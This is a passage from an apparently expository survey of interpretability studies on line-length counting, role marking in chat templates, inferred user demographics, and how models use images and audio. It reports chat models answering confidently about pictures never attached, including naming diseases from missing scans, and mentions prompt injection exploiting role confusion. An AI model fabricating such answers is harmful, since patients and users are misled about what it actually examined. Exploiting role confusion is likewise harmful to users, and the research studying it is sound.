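Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to work without the dictionary, partly to find out whether it was worth using. They give three reasons why the attempt failed. They didn't know what to look for, and trained probes on a mixture of the current position and the line width, two quantities that the model keeps separate. They didn't know where to look, because they hadn't expected the width to be present only at newline tokens. And they started with probes for a single direction, which can't show a curve.

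The researchers couldn't get the answer directly from the dictionary either. It contained dozens of features that all seemed related to newlines, and reading examples of each did not make the differences clear. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text they had wrapped at known widths. Once they knew the quantities involved, averages and probes gave a simpler account than the features did. They call the extra difficulty of a description in many small pieces a "complexity tax".

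This is a fair case for using sparse dictionaries to find hypotheses, and their weak results on practical tasks don't contradict it. A probe for harmful requests starts with a label, but the researchers had no label to start with here.

### Open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can test whether open models do the same. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe could read the character count. The last column gives the share of the variation among the average vectors that lies along three directions.

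| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% (all sizes) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

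Most of these models have a readable count and a smooth, ordered curve, and T-Tech also found dictionary features that peak at particular positions. Size doesn't explain the differences in performance, since the largest GPT-2 predicted 19.7% of the line breaks and the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%, probably because their training texts differ. The count became readable in later layers than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it was never most readable in the first two.

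A readable count doesn't guarantee good line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but one predicts far more of the breaks than the other. A model also needs the line width, a comparison of the count with that width, and the next word, but T-Tech's probes covered only the count.

Part of the helix's neat shape may come from principal component analysis, which tends to turn any smoothly changing series of vectors into waves that fit the length of the series. In three of the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150 at which T-Tech wrapped the text. Wrapping the same text at 100 characters would be a simple check. T-Tech's results are also purely correlational.

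Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing interventions on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Removing the three main directions of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random directions had little or no effect. So this model uses the count too, or at least something in those directions.

They then trained a small set of added weights to move the vectors for each count v towards a perfect helix,

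(cos 2πv/T, sin 2πv/T, v/T)

with T set to 155, without ever training on where the line breaks belonged. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the line breaks brought it down to 4.6. With five or more earlier lines to go by, the two methods differed by only 0.4 characters.

A more accurate count from a cleaner helix seems to explain little of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the cleaned-up helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9, so training must have changed something outside the helix that accounts for most of the improvement. Ordinary training also removed about two thirds of the error, while the fit to a perfect helix rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. The original model's errors were largest when it had only a few earlier lines, so its estimate of the width may have been a bigger problem than its count.

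The best evidence for boundary heads in an open model comes from other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in one layer tracked the distance to the end, each most active at a different stage. The same heads also track the distance when the prompt only implies the length, for example by listing several random strings of equal length. In that case the model stores the length at the mark that closes each string, as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the width at the newline. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at those marks with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, the model ended the next string close to the shorter length.

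In these heads, the queries for the current position and the keys for the target length lie on matching curves, and both curves show ringing. The study found signs that the same heads are active on tables with aligned columns, DNA sequences and tweets quoted in news articles. It shares two authors with the original study, so it isn't fully independent, but it uses a different model and anyone can repeat it.

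The geometry carries over less well to other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B represent the depth of nested brackets, code indentation, positions in tables and number size, but not line length. Bracket depth and table columns had mostly one-dimensional shapes, indentation needed two or three dimensions, and number size had no orderly shape.

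Even the bracket result is weaker than it sounds. In the smaller Gemma model, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only the vector for depth 0 is distinct. That looks more like a detector for being outside all brackets than a count of depth. The probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data but only 53–57% accurate on new data.

Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, studied two models with about 30 billion parameters that count well up to a point and then make mistakes. A linear probe could still recover the right count when the model's answer was wrong, but the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

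## How a model tells who wrote a message

A model often can't tell who wrote a message from the message's words alone. "The meeting is on Friday" could be a remark by the user, a line from a retrieved email or the model's own earlier reply, and the tokens would be the same in each case. The model receives all of these in one sequence, along with the system's instructions and tool results, separated only by the chat template's markers.

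The markers come at the start and end of a message, and the tokens between them have the same embeddings whoever wrote them. For the model to treat a message differently depending on its author, attention has to carry the role (system, user, tool or assistant) from the header to the message's tokens, or directly to a later position that uses it.

### The same text in three roles

Li and colleagues tested whether the vectors of a message differ when only its role changes. They wrote 150 neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, with no instructions, no role names and no "I" or "you". They placed each text at the start of a conversation as an assistant, user or system message, followed by the same question from the user. Any difference in the vectors therefore comes from the header and whatever else the template adds around the message.

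They used three measures. The first is based on the distances between the vectors for the three versions of a text. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to those two, then

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

and the ratios for the other two roles have the same form. If the user and system versions are 1 apart and the assistant version is 4 from each, R_A is 0.25 and the other two ratios are 1.6. R_A is the smallest of the three whenever the user and system versions are the closest pair. A layer counts as marking the model's own messages if this is true of at least 80% of 75 test texts, and a model counts if it has such a layer after the first third of the network. The mark, which Li and colleagues call a self-index, may appear on the message itself or at the last position before the reply.

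Thirteen of the 25 models have the mark. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version stands apart at all 64 layers for every test text. But one pair must always be closest, so a model could meet this criterion without treating its own messages specially. The other two measures help because they record the size of the difference.

The second measure compares the model's predictions of the next token at each position inside the message. If p and q are the probabilities from two versions, their divergence is

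KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

which is zero when the predictions are identical. Li and colleagues divided the divergence between the assistant version and the others by the divergence between the user and system versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models without the mark, 1.3 in models that have it but can't say which message is theirs, and 5.1 in models that can.

The third measure is how much of the difference in the vectors remains from the first third of the message to the last third. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others kept 99% of its size, while the difference between the user and system versions kept 50%. For comparison, the experimenters changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". The resulting difference kept 39% of its size.

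### Which message is yours?

Next, the experimenters asked each model who wrote the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as the options. When answering without written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models passed the test, meaning that they answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for their own messages than for those of either other role.

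All seven are among the 13 models with the mark. If having the mark and passing the test were unrelated, the probability of this would be

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models from n. The calculation treats the models as independent cases, although five of them come from Alibaba and several are close relatives, so the true probability is probably higher.

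The test is also easy to pass. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of its own messages and none of the others, but EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, with "you" for 17% of its own messages and 5% of the others. A model can have the mark and do even worse. GLM-4.6V-Flash has it at all 40 layers, but when it answered without reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for its own messages and 0.54 for others.

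Conversations rarely start with an assistant message, so Li and colleagues also placed the message after a user request. Five of 17 models passed in this order and, as before, all that passed had the mark. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, had neither the mark nor the ability when the message came first, so whether a model can identify its own messages depends partly on the layout of the conversation.

### Replacing the mark

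To test whether the models use the mark, Li and colleagues edited it. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which a text's vectors differ most between its assistant and user versions. If B is the matrix of these directions, h the vector to be changed and d the vector at the same place in the other version, the edited vector is

h′ = h + (dB − hB)Bᵀ

If the only direction is (1, 0), editing the vector (3, 5) with the donor (1, 4) gives (1, 5). The edit copies the first entry from the donor and leaves the second unchanged. "Removal" gives an assistant message the user version's values along the eight directions, and "installation" does the reverse.

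The table shows how often each model answered "you" before the edits and how much of the gap between assistant and user messages each edit closed. A value above 100% means the edit overshot, and a negative value means it widened the gap. The last column is a control that uses eight random directions.

| Model | "You" for own messages | "You" for user messages | Removal | Installation | Removal, random directions |
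|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |

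Removal worked in every case, but the effect of installation ranged from almost nothing in GLM-5.3-Flash to closing more than the whole gap in MiMo. For the two weakest models, the random control is less clean than it looks, and removing 64 random directions closed 35% of the gap even in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. Evidently a big enough disturbance can stop a model from answering "you", but it rarely makes a model start doing so, since installing random values closed at most 9% of the gap. Where installation worked, it is therefore better evidence than removal that these directions carry the role.

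The edits did not damage the models in general. When asked for the last number in the message or the product of two numbers, every model was still right at least 93% of the time.

### A game that depends on the author

Asking a model who wrote a message might prompt it to compute something it otherwise ignores. Li and colleagues therefore designed a number-guessing game in which the correct reply depends on who wrote a message, but no one asks the model who did. In that message, the writer says they have chosen a secret number. If the model wrote it, the model should reply "Go ahead", and if the user wrote it, the model should guess.

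Five of the seven cases in the table could play the game. MiMo and EXAONE mostly behaved as if they had chosen the number, regardless of who had announced it. In gpt-oss-120b, removing the mark from the model's own announcement changed its behaviour in all 100 games. In gpt-oss-20b, removing the mark made the model act as if it had chosen the number in 53 fewer games out of 100, and installing the mark made it do so in 56 more. Random directions changed behaviour in at most 2% of games.

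The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.8-27B. Without reasoning, removal didn't change any games, though the same edit had eliminated the answer "you". The experimenters never edited the role header, so the model may have identified the author from it. Installation changed up to a quarter of its games, and no edit in any model had an effect in the wrong direction.

### How much of the mark is formatting

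Some templates add more than a role word to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template inserts an empty reasoning block before the text. When Li and colleagues left the block out, the probability that the model answered "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained at only 9 of 64 layers. With reasoning, the model still answered "you" for 63% of its own messages.

The templates of all seven models that passed the main test add something of this kind, which suggests that some models rely on the extra formatting more than on the word "assistant". The mark is still real, because the network has to carry the information from the added tokens to other positions. Extra formatting isn't always necessary, since phi-4 has the mark without it and Gemma-4-31B can identify its messages without it when they follow a user's request. In gpt-oss-120b, hiding the added tokens from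 all later positions lowered the share of "you" only from 97% to 94%.

Li and colleagues suspect that models acquire the mark when developers train them as agents, which have to keep their own records apart from everything else. They point out that Qwen3.6-27B has the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but no mark. However, Qwen3.6-27B's template also lacks the empty reasoning block, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the format.

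### Text the model really wrote

The experimenters wrote all the texts, so these results concern the author that the template assigns. A model's real output might also be recognisable from its wording, without a header. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested this with five chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 20 prompts and then received its own answers and those of the other four. At every token, the experimenters measured the entropy of the model's next prediction, which is low when most of the probability falls on a few tokens.

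Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, presenting an answer as an assistant message lowered the entropy further, whichever model had written the answer. Models with about 2 billion parameters showed no entropy reduction on their own text, while at about 70 billion the reduction reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms).

The advantage also depended on training. OLMo-3 32B did not show it before chat training. After training on example replies, the model showed it only when the text had the assistant's header. Further training on preferences between replies extended it to text in a user message and to text without a template.

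Lower entropy doesn't have to mean that the model represents itself as the author. A model's own output consists mostly of tokens that it considered likely, and a text without surprises may simply make the model more confident about what comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by adding a single token of varying likelihood to a fixed text. If H is the entropy before the token, ΔH the change after it and S the token's surprise (−log of its probability), their results roughly fit

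ΔH / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

The slope a was similar in all conditions. The constant β was strongly negative at the start of an assistant reply and close to zero on web text, so in a reply the entropy falls even when the token is exactly as surprising as expected. Moving the vectors along the directions that represent surprise also changed the entropy, which suggests that surprise causes part of the effect.

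Models can sometimes report that a text isn't theirs. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food, began its answer for it with "Haggis is", and then asked it whether someone had inserted those words. Across five topics, the probability that it reported an insertion was between 0.56 and 0.99. They then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. For four of the topics, the probability fell below 0.01. The model apparently compares the answer with a topic it had already chosen while processing the request. Patching only the part along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect, so the report depends on different information from the drop in entropy.

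Earlier tests of self-recognition gave mixed results. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one study found that models could to some extent distinguish their own text, while another found that they instead chose the answer they rated best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) cites a study that found a direction in Llama 3 8B that makes the model claim or deny having written a text. More recently, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B can distinguish its own writing from that of people and other models with high accuracy from a sentence or two. The model was less likely to claim text it had written as another character when that character's vectors were further from the usual assistant's (a correlation of −0.88).

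### When style and markers disagree

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that writing style also shifts the role that a model's vectors represent, and can outweigh the template's markers when the two conflict. This is compatible with the finding that 13 models reliably mark their own messages, because the two experiments varied different things.

As a simplification, suppose the represented role is the sum of a contribution m from the markers and a contribution s from the style. Li and colleagues compared the same neutral text in two roles, so the difference was

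(m_assistant + s) − (m_user + s) = m_assistant − m_user

and the style cancelled out. Their experiment can detect a contribution from the markers however small it is compared with that of a distinctive style. A model can therefore mark its own messages on neutral text and still represent a text in the wrong role when its style suggests another author. The figure of 0.77 for Qwen3.8-27B is for neutral text only.

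### Guessing the writer's age, gender and education

Wording can also reveal something about the person who wrote a user message. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to generate synthetic conversations, role-playing users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They gave these conversations to Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained linear probes on its vectors to predict each trait. The probes were right 94–98% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

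Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how well the same traits could be predicted without model vectors, using a classifier based only on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. For the last column of the table, Garg trained the classifier on the conversations GPT-3.5 wrote and tested it on those Llama-2-Chat wrote.

| Trait | Always choosing the most common group | Probe on the model's vectors | Wording alone | Wording alone, new source |
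|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The probes did no better than the word frequencies, within the margin of error. A probe can pick up the same cues from the vectors even if the model has inferred nothing about the user. The drop in the last column shows that some of the cues came from the model that wrote the conversations. Garg points out that Llama 2 may still represent its user, but these accuracies can't establish that it does.

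Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, avoided this problem by controlling what the user mentioned. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained their probes only on the user's introduction, which either stated a trait or gave no information, so the probes could not learn which hobbies or foods go with which group. When a user mentioned stereotyped interests without stating a trait, all three models' vectors shifted towards the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race.

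For some groups, the stereotype outweighed what users said about themselves. For example, when a user who had said he was a man asked about clothing design, Gemma 2 9B represented him as a woman. Stated traits lasted better on neutral topics. After six further exchanges, the stated age group was still the most probable one in about 90% of conversations, but the stated gender was still the most probable in only 69% for Gemma. Moving the vectors along the probe's direction shifted them back towards the identity the user had stated.

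A model may not represent gender as a single property. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the wording of 1,034 prompts between styles associated with women and men, and separately varied the name at the end. Linear probes identified the style with more than 96% accuracy through most of the network, but identified the gender of the name with at most 71.7% accuracy. The two signals were largely independent, so a probe for one is a poor measure of the other.

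### Real users, and whether the guess matters

Real conversations contain much weaker cues. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 8,000 conversations whose writers had reported their own traits, and tested whether Kimi K2.6, a large open model, could guess those traits. Kimi scored 70.4 on English proficiency, such as whether the writer was a native speaker, compared with 58.9 for always choosing the most common group. It also beat this baseline on gender (58.6 against 49.8) but fell below it on age (50.5 against 52.8). It scored 33.0 on education, no better than a random guess. Kimi chose common groups, such as men and native speakers, too often.

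Linear probes on two smaller models also did best on English proficiency, but their scores were low, about 70 for a choice between two equally common groups. These results and Kimi's guesses suggest that the near-perfect scores of 2024 don't carry over to ordinary users.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether a writer's traits affect a model's answers by adding questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where groups differed significantly, the recommended salaries for the two most distant groups were $342 apart on average and $883 at most. On the yes-or-no questions, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. Recommended salaries could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations, so something other than the group had a much larger effect.

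Much of that effect came from the topic. Talk of luxury travel raised Llama's recommended salary, and talk of a tight budget or a job search lowered it. Gemma's recommendations for two users who discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,677 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't. When the users discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,483 for the same group and $1,508 for different groups. A different topic thus added $173 to $194 to the average difference, and a different group added $4 to $25, but most of the difference remained even when both were the same.

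Groups can also get different answers because they discuss different topics. Younger people talk about job searches more often, and conversations about job searches lead to lower recommended salaries, so younger people get slightly lower figures on average even if the model doesn't represent their age. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, it helped only with the political questions, perhaps because the other differences didn't depend on such characteristics.

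## Images and sound: what gets in and what is used

A text model can infer a user's mood or age only from the wording. A voice message also carries the speaker's tone, and a photograph can show things that nobody has described. Audio and images usually reach the network as vectors that don't come from the embedding table. A text prompt normally comes with them, so it is often unclear whether an answer came from the picture, the voice or the text.

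### From pixels and sound waves to vectors

A common way to build a model that accepts images is to connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into vectors of the same size as the language model's embeddings. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, built nine models this way by pairing each of three encoders with each of three language models.

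One of these encoders, a version of CLIP, takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14. That makes 24 columns and 24 rows, or 576 patches. Each patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, 588 numbers in all. CLIP turns every patch into a vector of 1,024 entries, which can also draw on the rest of the picture because CLIP's image encoder has no mask. For Llama 3 8B, the projector turns each of these into a vector of 4,096 entries. If the user adds a question of ten tokens, the language model receives 586 vectors:

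[p₁, p₂, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, e₁₀]

Each p is a projected patch and each e is the embedding of a text token. From here on, the layers process both in the same way.

Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector and left the weights of the encoder and the language model unchanged. They gave each model pictures with captions averaging 167 words and adjusted the projector so that the language model assigned higher probabilities to the captions' tokens. Developers of released models often train the encoder and the language model further as well.

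Sound takes a similar path. A program cuts the recording into short frames and measures the energy in each one at different pitches. An encoder turns the frames into vectors, and a projector fits them to the language model. In Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, the encoder is based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's projector as a single matrix that turns vectors of 1,280 entries into vectors of 4,096.

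Some developers train a model on several media from the start instead of adding images to a finished language model. The network then doesn't have to fit pictures into a space formed from text alone. In one such model, Meta's Chameleon from 2024, a separate program replaces each picture with 1,024 whole numbers from a codebook of 8,192, and the network looks up an embedding for each number, as it does for each text token. Other such models keep the patches as continuous vectors.

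In all these designs, the first step limits what the rest of the network can use. If two pictures produce the same vectors or codes, they are the same input by the identical-input test, no matter how different they look on the user's screen.

### What image vectors contain on arrival

A projected patch has no token number, so nobody can look up what it stands for. One way to interpret it is to find the most similar entries in the embedding table. Another is to multiply it by the model's decoding matrix, as if it were the final vector, and see which tokens score highest. When Krojer and colleagues tried both methods on 15 models, they found a recognisable match for only 32% of image vectors with the first and 24% with the second.

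Their own method, LatentLens, compares image vectors with the vectors of words in context. They ran about three million picture captions through each language model and stored the word vectors at several layers. For each image vector, they then found the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity. In one example, a patch showing a building was closest to the word "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The embedding table has one entry for "stories", whether it means floors or tales, but the word's vector in context differs between the two meanings.

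An image vector counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of its five closest words fitted the patch and its surroundings. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image vectors did. GPT-5's judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, but the criterion is generous, because a word also counted if it was only conceptually related to the patch or named something elsewhere in the picture. The share ranged from 86% for Molmo-7B-D to 33–35% for two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

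In many of the models, image vectors straight from the projector were most similar to text vectors from the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 16, rather than to the text embeddings. A text token's vector takes several layers to reflect the words around it. The projector seems to produce image vectors that already resemble these later text vectors, which may be why a language model trained only on text can use them.

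A model can write poor captions even when its image vectors are interpretable. The vectors from DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text, were also consistently interpretable. But models using it averaged 4.4 out of 10 for their captions, compared with 6.8 for models using the other two encoders. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found in the vectors affects a model's answers.

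### How long the later layers need the picture

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, measured how much image vectors change on their way through the network. One of their measures, the effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of vectors occupies. If λᵢ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i, then

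r = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If four directions each hold a quarter of the total, the effective rank r is 4. If one holds 97% and the other three hold 1% each, r is about 1.2. In six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the effective rank of the image vectors and two other measures of their geometry levelled off after a few layers, while the text vectors kept changing throughout.

They then tested whether processing the images in later layers matters. At a late layer, they replaced the image vectors with those from an earlier layer and left the text vectors alone. The captions kept almost the same meaning, however far apart the two layers were. When they replaced the text vectors instead, the captions changed more as the distance between the layers grew. But similarity of meaning is a coarse measure, and it might not detect that a caption gets the number on a street sign wrong.

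The model may still need image vectors in its later layers, even though they are nearly interchangeable with the early ones. Ghosh and colleagues removed all image vectors after a chosen layer. Removing them fairly early did little harm to single-token answers, but captions became much less accurate unless the vectors stayed until the later layers.

The difference probably comes from attention. For a short answer, the question's vectors may already contain the necessary information from the picture before the cut. In a caption, the network has to draw on the picture again for every new word, and after an early cut it can do so only in the first layers, before it has done much to predict the next word.

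### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

A model can also produce a convincing description without any picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about pictures that they had not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. They called an answer a mirage if it described the missing picture without expressing doubt. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that evaluators often add to benchmark questions, most models produced them 90–100% of the time.

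The model could have pointed out that there was no picture, because the sequence contained no image vectors. The mistake could be serious in medicine. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from missing scans, heart traces and skin photographs, it named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis. A patient whose upload failed without warning could receive such an answer.

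Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) without the pictures or video frames. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures or frames. The table shows results for three of the benchmarks. The last three rows cover only the questions that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro all failed to answer correctly without images.

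| | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MicroVQA (microscopy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without images | 47.9% | 43.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with images | 76.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without images | 44.6% | 37.9% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with images | 81.0% | 77.8% | 68.8% |
| Questions no model got right without images | 428 of 1,730 | 514 of 2,000 | 240 of 1,042 |
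| GPT-5.1 on these, with images | 67.1% | 41.1% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro on these, with images | 72.8% | 52.3% | 23.2% |

Some of the accuracy that models keep without images comes from guessing. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy on this benchmark, but only 52% of the part above guessing. On MicroVQA, the counts for Gemini 3 Pro give an accuracy of 32.1% without images and a gain of 36.7 points from adding them. This doesn't fit Asadi and colleagues' claim that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain.

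Still, the models clearly got many answers from the text. The best evidence is a small language model that can't receive images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it scored higher than all the leading image models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have used patterns in the wording of the questions and options.

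Benchmark developers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This seems to find too few of them. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table with this instruction than with the question alone.

### Why the models may still use the pictures

These results show that a high benchmark score doesn't prove a model used the pictures, but they don't show that models ignore the pictures they receive. As with the two documents about the museum's closing day, a model may use a picture when it is there and still give the same answer without it, because the text points to that answer too.

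The last two rows of the table are better evidence that the models use the images. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 67% and 73% of the remaining questions correctly once they had the images. The models had probably guessed wrong on some of these questions the first time, but guessing among the four options would give only about 25%. On MicroVQA, they scored 15% and 23%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, so these scores are not evidence that the images helped with the remaining questions.

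A more direct test is to keep the text fixed and change the picture. Jiang and colleagues did this in their word-rating experiment, and the photographs changed the ratings. In a second task, the models rated how easily a word brings an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7. For words that don't easily do so, Gemma 3's typical error was 1.66 without a picture, 1.91 with a photograph retrieved for another word and 2.67 with one retrieved for the word itself. The model evidently used what the photograph showed. Telling the models to consider only the text reduced such errors.

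Asadi and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the developers have since released newer ones, so the rates of invented descriptions may have changed. Anyone can repeat the basic check by asking a model about a picture without attaching one.

### Looking for mirages inside the network

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to detect from a model's vectors whether it was ignoring a picture it had received. They had two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, answer questions with and without the picture. They labelled the response given with the picture "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when not given the picture, had pointed out that it was missing or declined to answer.

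To control for topic and picture, they had another model rephrase each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with different labels. Linear probes trained on these pairs identified the label with 57–75% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that received only the words of the response reached 45–67%. In the closest case, the probe reached 68.0% and the classifier 66.7%.

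A different kind of probe, which compared the vectors from the runs with and without the picture, reached 97%. But the labels depend on what the model wrote in the run without the picture, so the probe may only have detected whether the model had refused to answer.

The labels are also uncertain. A model may give the same answer twice because it ignored the picture, or because it read the picture correctly and the text happened to suggest the same answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text and one in which it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. They base this on differences between benchmarks and have not tested it by changing the vectors.

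### Words and tone of voice

A recording contains both the words and the way someone says them. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested which of the two determines a model's judgment of emotion. Actors read neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotions. Given only the recording, the five models that accept sound identified the emotion in 16.5% to 34.9% of cases. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 16.9%.

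The experimenters then added a written transcript, which contained no new information because the words were already in the recording. Accuracy fell from 34.0% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni but rose from 34.9% to 41.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so adding a transcript doesn't always make a model use the voice less.

On recordings of sarcastic speech, in which words and tone conflict, the models scored between 35.8% and 38.5%, slightly below the 39.0% they would get by always choosing the most common emotion. They also did worse than that baseline on laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the words than on the sound of the voice. But the scores would be just as low if the models couldn't recognise emotion in a voice at all, rather than recognising it and giving more weight to the words.

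### Checking first that the model can hear the difference

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, therefore tested what each model could recognise from the recording alone before they studied its internal vectors. They then created conflicts by adding a false claim to the written prompt, such as that the speaker is an adult male when the voice is a woman's. The prompt also warned that the description and the recording might not match.

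On average, the models followed the text in 78% of conflicts across emotion, gender and sarcasm. This average excludes SALMONN, one of the six models. Without sarcasm, it was 86%. The table gives the percentages for emotion and gender. Guessing would match the voice 12.5% of the time for emotion and 50% for gender.

| Model | Emotion right from voice alone | Follows false text on emotion | Gender right from voice alone | Follows false text on gender |
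|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audex | 60.9 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 54.1 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| SALMONN | 15.0 | 83.9 | 44.7 | 70.7 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 13.5 | 93.1 | 51.3 | 96.1 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 9.9 | 78.3 | 56.1 | 89.1 |

For the first three models, the text overrode something they could recognise. Qwen2-Audio identified the speaker's gender almost perfectly from the voice, but accepted false claims about it 95% of the time. The last three could hardly do either task from the voice, so they had little besides the text to go on. Phi-4-multimodal passed the check for emotion with 13.5%, but that is only one point above guessing, which is too little to show any ability. The average of 78% therefore mixes models that disregard the voice with models that can't interpret it.

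The conflict here is also with a statement about the speaker rather than the spoken words. A model might reasonably give weight to what the user writes, although the warning in the prompt makes this less reasonable.

### How a written claim overrides the voice

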